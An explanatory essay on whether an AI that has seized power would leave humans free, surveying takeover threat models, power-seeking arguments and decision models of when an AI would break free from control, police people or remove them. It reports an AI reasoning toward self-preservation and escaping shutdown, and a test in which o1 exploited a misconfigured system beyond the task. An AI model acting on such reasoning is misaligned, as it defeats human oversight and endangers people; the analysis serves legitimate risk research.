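# Would a self-preserving AI that has secured power leave humans free to pursue their own ends?

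## What is being asked, and about what kind of AI?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize effectively all power on Earth, against their developers' intentions. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for years over whether this could happen and how to prevent it, but they have written much less about what would follow. An AI that had taken over and wanted to survive and keep its power might kill everyone, govern people closely, or keep people away from what it needed and otherwise ignore them.

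The question concerns an AI that has secured power, meaning that no human or group of humans could remove it, shut it down or retrain it (change its goals or habits by training it further). *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a stronger condition, in which a superintelligent agent has no significant rivals or opposition and can set policy for the whole world alone. Bostrom calls such an agent a "singleton". An AI that has secured power, by contrast, may still have to deal with sabotage or a second powerful AI. It also may not have taken power by force, since people might hand it control step by step, or a small group might install it on purpose.

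How likely any of this is is a separate question. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a well-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It holds that by 2070 it will be feasible to build powerful AI systems that plan and act, and there will be strong incentives to build them. Giving them the right goals will be much harder than building ones with wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy. Some of these will seek power over humans, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power. Those steps all concern likelihood. The final step is that this loss would be an existential catastrophe, which depends on what happens afterward. "Disempowerment" could cover a massacre or a world in which most people carry on much as before under a ruler they cannot remove.

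Someone can reject the early steps of the argument and still find the last one worth examining. For example, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he expects people to act against the risk. He still assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI has gained power and works out what would follow for everyone else.

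### Why an AI would keep itself going

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with almost any other goal, as money does for people. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that survival would be such a goal for machines, using the example of a chess-playing robot because nobody would expect one to cause harm. He gave the reasoning in a talk the same year, transcribed as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so any course of action that ends with the robot unplugged scores very badly by the robot's own standard, and it will look for another. This requires only that the robot choose its actions by their consequences, not that it fear death.

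Bostrom made the general argument that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future has a reason to make sure it survives, because it can then act later to make the goal more likely to be achieved. Similar reasoning gives it cause to keep its goals unchanged, think better, improve its technology and gather resources. How far the goal extends matters because, as Carlsmith notes in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, an AI that must finish a coding task in ten minutes may have no time to hack its way to more computing power, however useful that power would be.

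*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov 2026) gives a simple model of an AI's choice between staying under human control and breaking free. The AI earns a reward r at every step while it runs, and at every step humans shut it down with probability p. It values a reward one step away at γ times the same reward now, so a patient AI has a γ just below 1. If it stays under human control, it can expect a total of r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it breaks free at once, it loses a one-off amount C and then collects γr/(1 − γ) with no risk of shutdown. With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, staying is worth about 50r and breaking free is worth 99r minus C, so the AI does better by breaking free unless C is more than about 49 steps' worth of reward. With γ at 0.5, staying is worth about 2r and breaking free at most r, so the AI would stay under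 human control even if C were zero.

Saklakov assumes that an attempt to break free always succeeds, which biases the model towards confrontation, but this does not matter where the AI's power is already secure. In the safe state, the AI collects r at each step whatever happens to the humans, so in the model it has no reason to harm or spare them once it is free.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in simplified environments, the tendency holds for most goals and not only for well-chosen examples. In these environments, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a score. Suppose the agent can settle in any one of a thousand states, one of which is shutdown. If a thousand different scores are assigned to the states in every possible order, shutdown gets the top score in one out of every thousand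 assignments. In all the others, an agent that maximizes its long-run average score does better by staying on. The paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, where running into a ghost leaves the player with a single final screen, while every other direction keeps thousands of outcomes within reach. For most ways of scoring the outcomes, including ones unrelated to the game's real points, the best play avoids the ghost.

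Most reward functions favour keeping options open, and an agent that no longer runs has no options. This result describes optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and trained systems rarely behave optimally. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* loosens the requirement of optimality by considering decision-making that ranges from optimal to random. The word "most" also counts every reshuffling of a reward function's scores equally, whereas developers try to pick a good reward function. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand formally whether, when or why this kind of power-seeking takes power away from others. They conjecture, but have not proved, that patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

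Thorstad objects to an earlier step in the argument. He says an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help with many goals, let alone pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him with many of his aims, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This is a serious objection to the prediction that AIs will try to seize the world. It matters less here, where we are assuming the AI already holds power and wants to keep it. But a version of it still favours humans, because even if crushing them would slightly serve the AI's main goal, the AI might have other goals that weigh against it.

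In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he doubts that the claim will predict much, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that has secured power is close to that case, so the claim is most useful for the kind of AI considered here.

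A self-preserving AI might be trying to preserve itself or its goals. People mostly value their own survival for its own sake, but Bostrom points out that an AI need not. Software can move between machines and copy itself exactly, so an AI that wants to survive only for the sake of its goal could scrap its own hardware, provided a successor with the same goal took over. It would also resist retraining that left it running with a different goal. Bostrom therefore treats the preservation of goals as more basic than the preservation of any particular body or program. An AI that valued its own survival as an end might instead accept new goals to keep running.

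Bostrom argues that an AI whose only goal was to survive could still want more resources than it needs to keep running. It could use them for backup systems and stronger defences, and once self-copying space probes make matter easy to collect, even a tiny gain in safety can be worth the effort. He makes the same point about an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32, as long as it had no better use for those resources.

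### A misaligned AI and a narrowly aligned one

Two kinds of AI could end up in this position. One is a misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers meant it to have. Thorstad finds that some writers instead define misalignment by goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, and others by unintended behaviour that stems from a system's objectives. On any of these definitions, misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad's mildest example is a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, and a world under its control might be quite pleasant.

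Bostrom gives a harsher example, in which developers set out to build a research mathematician and get a system whose only final goal is to calculate more decimal places of pi. Similar errors have already happened on a small scale. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned the goal of collecting keys, and when keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. The pi calculator is an indifferent AI, one that gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans. Bostrom worries that this indifference would not protect people, because such an AI might cooperate for as long as cooperation produced more digits, but would turn on humanity as soon as it expected more digits from a world without humans.

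A narrowly aligned AI has no such fault from the point of view of the few people who control it. It faithfully carries out their wishes and gives no independent weight to anyone else's. An example would be an AI that runs the army, the police and the tax office and accepts instructions only from a president and a handful of aides. Bales mentions in passing that a group of humans might use AI systems to seize power for themselves and so disempower everyone else. The AI may stop when its controllers tell it to, because its goal is to do what they wish, but nobody could make it stop against their wishes. It has the same reason to protect itself as the chess robot, since it can do nothing for its controllers once their opponents have switched it off.

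The two kinds of AI can look alike from outside. Saklakov calls an AI misaligned if its reward function contains no penalty for harming or disempowering humans. By that definition, the president's AI could be misaligned towards the whole population while working exactly as its builders intended. Any restraint from the pi calculator would depend on goals that nobody chose, whereas restraint from the president's AI would depend on what a few people want done with everyone else.

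### What it would mean to leave people free

"Leaving humans free" can mean several things, and an AI might grant some of them and withhold others. Three tests keep them apart:

1. People stay alive.
2. People can pursue their own projects without being stopped.
3. People can change the terms under which they live.

A prisoner serving a life sentence passes the first test but fails the second. The subjects of an easygoing absolute monarch may pass the first two but fail the third, because they live as they like under rules they cannot change.

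The tests draw on distinctions in Bales's paper, which sets extinction aside and separates three ways of losing power. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a decent life, with food and shelter, social ties and meaningful things to do, and it corresponds roughly to failing the second test. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses influence over the shape of civilisation, and it bears on the third test. Domination, which Bales defines as being under someone's illegitimate power, also bears on the third. He takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit the view that someone can dominate others without using that power. If that is right, an AI with secured power would probably dominate people however kindly it behaved, though theories of freedom differ on how much unused power matters.

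The third test can also be met to different degrees. No one can vote out an AI that has secured power, but it might let people make and change their own laws as long as they kept a few prohibitions it had set. Bales describes a larger version, in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs its own affairs while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People in that world could change a great deal about their lives but would have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy.

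### When an AI's gain is a human loss

Bales distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. Power-over always has a loser, because someone must be dominated, but one person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich and able to do much more than before, and the patients may be able to do more too. The arguments about instrumental goals concern power-to, because the capacity to get things done helps with almost any goal. Concluding that humans lost power because an AI gained it therefore requires further premises.

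Bales finds two sets of premises that would supply it. One starts from the reasons an AI might have to control people, such as wanting their labour or fearing that they would shut it down or build a competitor. For this to lead to severe disempowerment, he argues, the AI's abilities probably have to fall within what he calls a Goldilocks zone. An AI that is too weak cannot control people, while one that is strong enough gains little by controlling them, because it does every job better than they can and has nothing to fear from their anger. Force must also serve the AI better than trade. Among nations it often doesn't, because war damages even the winner and provokes retaliation. Bales adds in a footnote that an AI might pass through the zone, disempower humanity for a time, and then leave us "to our own devices", particularly if its goals were limited in scope.

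An AI that has secured power is by definition above the bottom of that zone. Whether it is also above the top depends on what people could still do to it. Even an AI that is safe from removal might see reasons to watch them.

The other set of premises concerns resources. An AI could take the land, energy and materials that people live on without aiming to control anyone. People could lose what they need even if they posed no threat and had nothing to offer. The argument requires an AI with broadly scoped goals, which cover long stretches of time and large regions of space, and for which more is always better. For example, an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible might find a use for every resource, while one whose goal is to give sound advice on a single stock trade within the next minute would need very little.

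Bales considers the existing arguments for these premises speculative and the matter unsettled, but he grants that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if the strongest assumptions hold. The question here assumes that the AI has already secured power, so some of his premises are true by assumption. It leaves open how far-reaching the AI's goals are, and how much an AI with far-reaching goals would give up by leaving people the resources they live on.

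## What would it cost the AI to leave humans alone?

An AI with far-reaching goals could find a use for everything people live on, including the sunlight that grows their food. Several researchers have estimated that it would lose around a billionth of its resources or less by leaving those things alone. They disagree about whether the AI would spare anyone even at so small a loss.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

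The simplest estimate concerns an AI that wants all of the Sun's energy. It could build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and Earth would freeze in the dark unless the AI left a gap for it. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates how much of the Sun's energy the AI would give up by leaving that gap.

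The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over an imaginary sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth catches the light that falls on a disc with Earth's own radius R, and the area of that disc is πR². Dividing the disc by the sphere gives Earth's share:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

Earth's radius R is about 6.4 million metres, and its distance d from the Sun is about 150 billion metres. Earth's share of the Sun's output, R²/(4d²), is therefore about 4.5 parts in ten billion. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the sunlight that Earth intercepts at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and the Sun's whole output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, which gives nearly the same share, five parts in ten billion.

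This estimate assumes that the gap moves with Earth. A rigid shell would need a ring-shaped gap along all of Earth's orbit, taking up R/d of the sphere, or about one part in 23,000. An AI with separate collectors could avoid most of that loss by steering them out of Earth's sunlight, though it would also have to keep their waste heat from warming the planet.

Yudkowsky notes that a person runs on about 100 watts, so all 8 billion people need about 800 billion watts. That is about four millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth. Ordinary farming needs much more light than this, because crops store only a small part of the energy that falls on them.

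### Why delay costs more than sunlight

The Sun is a tiny part of what a powerful AI might reach. Ord estimates that starlight from all the galaxies a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect totals 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The sunlight reaching Earth is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of that. An AI that planned to spread so far would lose much more by setting out late than by leaving Earth its sunlight.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) that leaving humans alone would mainly slow the AI down. He guessed that an AI could get between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans, mostly by saving time. The AI would begin its industrial expansion (the rapid build-up of factories, energy capture and computing) on Earth, where the mines, power stations and chip factories already are. Expanding as fast as possible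 would wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people as a side effect. Christiano finds this more plausible than humans dying because the AI builds a Dyson sphere around the sun.

Fast industrial growth on Earth would be dangerous because of the heat it produces. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. If factories gave off waste heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the planet would have to warm by six or seven degrees Celsius to radiate it away. That is roughly a thousand times the power humanity uses now, but an industry that doubled every month would reach that level in under a year.

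To spare people, the AI would have to limit its industry on Earth until its factories elsewhere caught up. Suppose this left it with half the industry it would otherwise have had on a certain date. If its industry doubled every month, it would stay one month behind its original schedule, rather than being half as rich forever.

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He adds that the delay would be more like hours or days on the faster view of AI progress that he associates with MIRI. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

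Delay would permanently reduce what the AI could reach, because the universe is expanding. Every year, some distant galaxies recede past the point where even something travelling at the speed of light could reach them. Ord calculates that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. By waiting a month, the AI would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion, which falls within Christiano's range. The loss is still large in absolute terms. Ord counts about three galaxies lost for every year of delay, so a month's delay would mean losing a quarter of a galaxy, or at least ten billion stars.

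Delay would be the AI's main loss only if it wanted to expand far beyond the solar system. If it never left, it would again lose about one part in 60 billion of the light still to come by waiting a month, since the Sun should shine for roughly another five billion years. It would lose 4.5 parts in ten billion, about 27 times as much, by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

Greenblatt also separates the price by what the AI decides to save:

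- Preserving Earth, without catastrophic damage to the environment, would probably cost less than a billionth of the AI's resources.
- Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would cost less than that, though he gives no separate figure.
- Scanning people's brains and keeping them only as digital copies might cost about a trillionth, or even less.

He counts scanning as death if the person would object to it on reflection.

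Of these options, only preserving Earth would leave people alone in any ordinary sense, and it would require the AI to give up the most. People in a shelter would be alive, but they would have lost the farms, cities and open country where they had pursued most of their projects. An AI that cared a little about human survival and nothing about how people lived would have a reason to choose an option that required it to give up less. Even preserving Earth, though, would require the AI to give up very little.

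### Why a low price does not settle the matter

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the MIRI researcher Nate Soares explains why an indifferent AI would destroy humanity. A common objection is that Earth holds very little energy compared with the rest of the universe, so the AI might as well mine asteroids. Soares answers that the AI can take the asteroids, the Sun and the biosphere, and will take each one that yields more energy than extraction requires.

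An AI could get some energy from burning living things. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. Even if this held for the whole planet, the Sun gives off that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second. Christiano calls the gain a rounding error compared with what the AI would lose through delay. But an AI that is indifferent to humans has no reason to give up even a tiny gain. Soares suggests that a little extra energy early on could speed up the AI's thinking or its space probes, letting it reach galaxies it would otherwise miss.

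His condition leaves a narrow exception. An indifferent AI would not take anything that took more effort and resources to extract than it was worth, just as people leave low-grade ore in the ground. This would protect people from deliberate harvesting, but not from an AI that heated the planet or blocked the Sun for other reasons, and better technology would keep making what was left easier to take.

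In an earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to make Omohundro's claims about resource-gathering more precise. They model an agent that takes a series of actions, each of which uses resources and may produce more. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), quotes their conclusion that under very general assumptions rational agents will "tend to seize all available resources". But an agent can be rational and still have a goal that gives it a reason to leave something alone.

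Yudkowsky illustrates the point about indifference with Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky was writing. Earth receives about the same fraction of the sun's light as $77 is of that fortune. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because it is a tiny part of his wealth. He might spend it on an expensive cookie, but his wanting the cookie would explain the purchase far better than the size of his fortune would. Even if he spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

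Someone could object that people would be asking the AI to let them keep something, whereas the stranger asks Arnault for a gift. Most humans would see a moral difference, but an indifferent AI would give no weight to who had the sunlight first. The objection therefore works only if the AI has some concern for people or their claims.

Greenblatt's dispute with Soares and Yudkowsky is over whether the AI would give up any resources at all to leave humans alone. Greenblatt thinks human extinction is unlikely even after a takeover, but accepts that everyone would die if the AI had effectively all power and no motive of any kind to keep people alive. Soares and Yudkowsky's argument does not require the AI's loss from leaving humans alone to be large. Let c be the share of its resources that the AI would lose by leaving humans alone, and let w be the largest share it would give up to do so. The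 AI leaves them alone if w is greater than c. If w is zero, lowering c from a billionth to a trillionth makes no difference. If w is a millionth and c is a billionth, the AI would be willing to give up a thousand times more than it needs to.

If the AI would give up little by leaving humans alone, that also affects the strength of an argument about takeover itself. Thorstad describes two ways in which an AI's goals could be bad enough to make it accept catastrophe. In "catastrophic underweighting", it gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. He argues that the known examples of training gone wrong are far less extreme than this, and that many of them involve very simple systems.

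Once an AI has secured power, its other goals should be less likely to outweigh its concern for humans. An AI deciding whether to seize power might stand to gain nearly everything it wants. After it has secured power, it might gain only another billionth of what it wants by taking what people have left. A modest concern for people could therefore be too weak to stop the AI from taking over, yet easily strong enough to make it leave them Earth afterwards.

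### When the price stops being low

All these estimates assume that a month's delay matters to the AI only because some galaxies move out of reach in that time. An impatient AI would also value later rewards less simply because they came later. Greenblatt warns that a very small motive to spare people might not be enough if waiting a month made the AI lose more than a millionth of what it values.

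That threshold is easy to cross. An investor who discounts the future at 3% a year, which is ordinary patience by human standards, values something a month away at about a quarter of a percent less than the same thing today. An AI with the same discount rate would lose about 2,500 times Greenblatt's threshold by waiting a month. Its loss from sparing people would rise from one part in 60 billion to one part in 400.

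An extremely impatient AI might be safer. If it cared only about the next few days, it would gain little from an industrial expansion that took years to produce results, so it might never start one. The more dangerous AI is patient enough to build on a huge scale but impatient enough to mind every week of delay. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a distant victory and more reason to accept a deal now. This makes such an AI less likely to end up in charge, but it would not help people if one did.

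Even a patient AI can lose much more by protecting people if it has a competitor. Suppose two AIs have equal amounts of industry, both double it every month, and each ends up with a share of the universe in proportion to its industry. If one pauses for a month to protect people and the other doesn't, the other will have twice as much industry, and the one that paused will end up with a third of the universe instead of half. It loses a third of what it could have expected, while a sole ruler would lose one part in 60 billion from the same pause. If the larger AI could defeat the smaller one, the AI that paused might lose everything.

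Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' head start can greatly change who gets the resources, even though it hardly changes the total available. Soares replied that he does not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. On this point, his view of AI progress is more reassuring for humans, since an AI that won quickly and completely would have no one to race.

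Two AIs could also agree to slow down together. If both paused for a month, neither would fall behind the other, and each would lose only the one part in 60 billion. Each would need some way to check that the other was keeping the agreement, and the agreement would have to cover every AI able to expand on its own. Greenblatt points out that if even some of the AIs with power want a fast expansion, it will happen unless the others coordinate with them or fight them.

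The AI might also want Earth in particular. Christiano gives the example of an AI that cares about turning this planet into a giant data centre. No number of distant galaxies would make up for losing Earth, so Earth's tiny share of the universe would not indicate how much the AI would lose by leaving humans alone.

### An AI that can have enough

The AIs considered so far always want more resources. An AI might instead have a satiable goal, one it can achieve with modest resources. If it needed a few billion watts and had no use for any more, it would lose nothing by leaving the rest to humans.

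Yudkowsky accepts that his argument depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight. His first reason for expecting this is that companies want systems that can cure cancer, and an easygoing system that gives up early is less useful to them. If an AI escaped from OpenAI, settled in the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect someone to build an ambitious AI. It is weaker evidence about which AI would end up in charge, because once an AI has secured power, it can stop anyone from replacing it with a more ambitious one.

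Yudkowsky's second reason is that training AIs on hard problems teaches them to be persistent, and that harder problems will make them more so. OpenAI's o1 model showed this kind of persistence in a 2024 security test, in which it had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, or flag. The software failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the software that printed the flag. But an AI could pursue a goal relentlessly without wanting more once it had achieved it. In this test, o1 needed only one flag, and a second copy of it would have been no use.

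Yudkowsky partly answers this objection with a more technical argument. He suggests that training is likely to leave an AI with a jumble of goals, perhaps a hundred of them. If even one has no built-in limit in space, time or effort, the AI can always do slightly better by using more energy. He also doubts that an AI content with good-enough results would stay that way. It would have no objection to building a tireless successor, since the successor would deliver a good-enough result too. This shows only that the AI might build one, not that it would, since doing nothing might be easier.

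Goals can also fall between these extremes. Suppose an AI holds a share r of all reachable resources and scores its success as r/(r + k), where k, the share that would earn it half of a perfect score, is one millionth. If the AI already holds nearly everything, giving up a billionth of its resources lowers its score by only about a millionth of a billionth, while an AI that valued every unit of resources equally would lose a full billionth. The first AI would need far less reason to spare Earth, but if it had no concern for people at all, it would still take the extra resources.

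Even an AI whose goal has a definite end point may still have a reason to keep acting, like Bostrom's AI that keeps checking whether it really has made 32 paperclips. Each check is worth less than the last, so almost any competing consideration could stop it, but without one it would continue. Greenblatt allows that an AI might dislike change or have no interest in rapid expansion. He doubts this would improve people's chances much, because other AIs might expand anyway and people could still die as a side effect of whatever the AI did instead. The danger from other AIs is smaller if one AI rules alone.

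Bostrom points out that an AI bent only on survival could still want more resources for its own safety. For such an AI, delaying expansion into space may do more harm by reducing its safety than by putting galaxies out of reach. Ord notes that a civilisation spread across many planets and stars could withstand disasters that would destroy it in one place. But he also calculates that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved a civilisation's chance of surviving until launch by just one part in five billion.

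The same trade-off can work against waiting. Suppose an AI that exists only on Earth has a one-in-a-million chance each month of being destroyed, and that spreading into space would end the danger. A month's delay would then reduce what it could expect to achieve by a millionth, about 60,000 times the reduction from lost galaxies. It could avoid much of this loss by sending a few copies of itself away early, which would take little industry and do little harm to Earth. The remaining risk would depend partly on what people, or another AI they built, could still do to it.

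## What would the AI have to forbid to stay secure?

People who have built one superintelligence could build another. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives this as a second reason for an indifferent AI to destroy humanity, besides gaining our energy. He accepts that people alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but thinks the next one they build could threaten the first.

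That rival AI would start far behind, because the first AI would already hold most of the world's computers and factories. But the rival could do a lot of harm without winning. If it could wreck some of the first AI's data centres or space probes, it might demand a share of the universe in return for leaving them alone. Even a one-in-a-million chance of having to hand over a tenth of everything is an expected loss of one part in ten million, about 6,000 times what a patient AI would lose by delaying its expansion for a month to keep Earth livable.

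### Watching people or removing them

Soares thinks the AI would find it much easier to take people apart for materials than to protect itself from the next superintelligence they might build. If it let people live, it would have to either make everything it owned strong enough to withstand that superintelligence, or watch everyone closely enough to stop every attempt to build one, while people did their best to evade surveillance.

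A reply in the same thread disputes that watching people would be any burden. It estimates that several superintelligent AI guards per person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The guards could also run people's housing and local machinery. The AI would only need more copies of the secure software and robots it already used everywhere else.

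A rough calculation supports the reply. Suppose each person's guards used 1,000 watts in total, ten times what the person's body uses. Guards for 8 billion people would need 8 trillion watts, or about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output.

Soares could be right that removing people is easier, and the reply could be right that guarding them takes almost no resources. To illustrate how an AI might choose, suppose, with invented numbers, that everything it could lose is worth 1. If it ignores humans, it has a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything to a rival AI, an expected loss of 10⁻⁶. If it polices them, it loses 10⁻¹². If it removes them, it loses 10⁻¹⁵ plus whatever value it places on them.

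| What the AI does | Loss if it places no value on humans | Loss if it values humans at 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores humans | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Polices humans | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| Removes humans | 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10⁻⁹ |

An AI that places no value on humans loses less by removing them than by policing or ignoring them. If it values them at a billionth of everything it has, it loses least by policing them.

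An AI choosing between removing people and policing them will police them if it values them more than what it would gain by removing them, which is just under 10⁻¹² in this example. That rule holds whatever the numbers, but the other conclusions depend on them. If hunting down every last survivor took more resources than guarding everyone, even an indifferent AI would police people. If the AI became so strong that a human-built rival posed a risk of only 10⁻¹³, it would lose less by ignoring people than by policing them.

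The example also leaves out what an AI that polices people would lose by keeping Earth livable, which it still has to do. For a patient AI, that loss is about one part in 60 billion, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. This is 17 times the loss from using guards but still far below 10⁻⁹, so the second AI would still choose policing.

The AI must also account for the chance that its guards fail. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and bring the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. But suppose the chance were one in a billion, and the AI would lose everything if the guards failed. The expected loss from policing humans would then be slightly more than 10⁻⁹ of everything it has, so even the AI that valued humans at 10⁻⁹ would do slightly better by removing them. The guards' reliability therefore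 matters much more than their energy use.

### Before the AI's control is complete

An AI that has only just won might struggle to power these guards, even though they use a tiny part of the Sun's output. The 8 trillion watts in the calculation above is about 40% of all the power humanity uses today, and an AI that had not yet built its own power stations and robots could not easily spare that much.

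Christiano thinks a weak AI might find it hard to be sure that humans were no threat unless it killed them. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt makes a similar point about an AI that has taken over without gaining total dominance. Humans would still pose a slight threat, so killing most of them might improve its chances of keeping power. He doubts that a very small wish to keep people alive would prevent many of these deaths.

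Suppose that killing most people would cut such an AI's chance of losing power from 1% to 0.1%. The AI would spare them only if it valued them at more than 0.9% of everything it stood to lose. Greenblatt counts anything above 0.1% as a large motivation. He also suggests that killing fewer people might help the AI keep human allies while it still needed them.

How an AI secured its power determines how many people it has left to police. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects the AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He argues that if the AI's industry threatened to boil the oceans, people would resist desperately, and would either defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. He sees few stable outcomes in which billions die and the survivors cause so little trouble that the AI lets them live. He gives a 63% chance that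 a superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or keeps a tiny fraction in something like a zoo, and an 8% chance of an outcome in between.

Levin's argument is strongest for an AI that starts wrecking the planet while people can still fight back. An AI whose power is already secure could disarm people without killing them. If it also limited its industry on Earth, it would keep people alive and give them less reason to fight, which would make them easier to police.

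Levin also questions whether a ruling AI would weigh its losses this way. He says that when current AI systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or openly malicious persona. An AI that behaved like this might kill people even at great loss to itself, so we could not predict its behavior from its expected losses.

### How a patient AI treats a small risk

Saklakov's model from January 2026 describes more exactly how much an AI would give up to remove a threat. As before, p is the chance of shutdown at each step, γ measures the AI's patience and C is the one-time loss from breaking free. The model also assumes that p stays the same however the AI behaves. Since nothing changes from one step to the next, the AI gains nothing by waiting, so it breaks free either immediately or never.

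If C is measured in steps' worth of reward, the AI breaks free when

C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The first term is what the AI earns after breaking free, and the second is what it expects to earn if it stays under human control. An AI with γ at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown per step would sacrifice up to 3.7 steps of reward to escape. If escape carries no penalty, the condition simplifies to γ > 1/(1 + √p). With a 1% chance of shutdown, any AI with γ above about 0.91 would break free. An AI with a lower γ would stay, because it earns nothing during the step in which it breaks out.

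The same formula works for an AI that has already won, if p is the chance per step that people build a rival that destroys it and C is the reward it would have to give up to end that danger permanently. If p is one in 10,000, an AI with γ at 0.9 would tolerate the danger even if it could end it without giving up any reward, while an AI with γ at 0.999 would give up about 90 steps of reward to end it.

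So patience affects people's chances in two opposite ways. A patient AI would have more reason than an impatient one to spare people's surroundings, because it loses very little by delaying its expansion to keep Earth livable. It would also have more reason to control what people did, because it has much more to lose from a small risk that continues for a long time. The formula does not require the AI to kill anyone, since controlling every chip factory would serve just as well if that ended the danger.

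Saklakov also treats the conflict as a game in which humans choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. He assumes each side knows the other's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, humans do best to shut it down first, and an AI that expects this has no reason to cooperate. Peace is stable only if the AI would be worse off fighting.

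Once the AI has secured power, it has to decide whether to trust people not to build a rival. Treating them well could give them less reason to try. But Saklakov conjectures that in a world with several AIs, a single one with something to gain from fighting could draw all the others into conflict. The same problem would arise with billions of people. If only one person in a million wanted to build a rival, that would be 8,000 people, enough to staff a large laboratory. Good treatment might make policing easier, but the AI could hardly rely on it alone.

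### When an AI would have enough security

An AI that wanted only to survive might never consider itself safe enough. If it always chose the action that gave it the best chance of surviving, it would remove people as long as they added anything to its risk, however successful it had already been. It would spare them only if removing them was more dangerous than leaving them alive, or if they made it safer. For example, people might restart the AI if a fault stopped every copy at once, though it would have to believe that they would want to.

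Another AI might want only to keep its yearly risk of destruction below a fixed threshold, such as one in a million. If policing people achieved that, it would have no need to remove them. But removing them would also achieve it, so the AI would need some further reason to prefer policing, such as a small preference for keeping people alive.

The threshold also has to cover some period of time. At a yearly risk of one in a million, the AI would have less than a one-in-20,000 chance of surviving ten million years. To have a 99% chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep its yearly risk to about one in a billion. An AI with a threshold like that would behave almost like one that always wanted more safety. It would also have to be very sure of its estimates, because a small doubt about whether its guards worked could outweigh the risk it had calculated.

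Saklakov's model can show how much the two kinds of AI differ. Saklakov calls an incentive to fight significant only if fighting would gain the AI at least 5%, partly because nobody can estimate an AI's incentives exactly. He means this as a guide for people judging an AI, but suppose one AI followed it as a rule and ended a threat only if this improved its prospects by at least 5%, while another acted on any gain. If ending the threat loses the AI only one step and γ is 0.99, the AI that acts on any gain ends the threat once the risk per step passes about one in 10,000, and the AI with the 5% rule waits until the risk passes about six in 10,000. If both AIs are more patient, with γ at 0.9999, these thresholds fall to about one in 100 million and five in a million. The higher threshold is then about 500 times the lower one, instead of about six times, so it matters more to people which AI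 is in charge.

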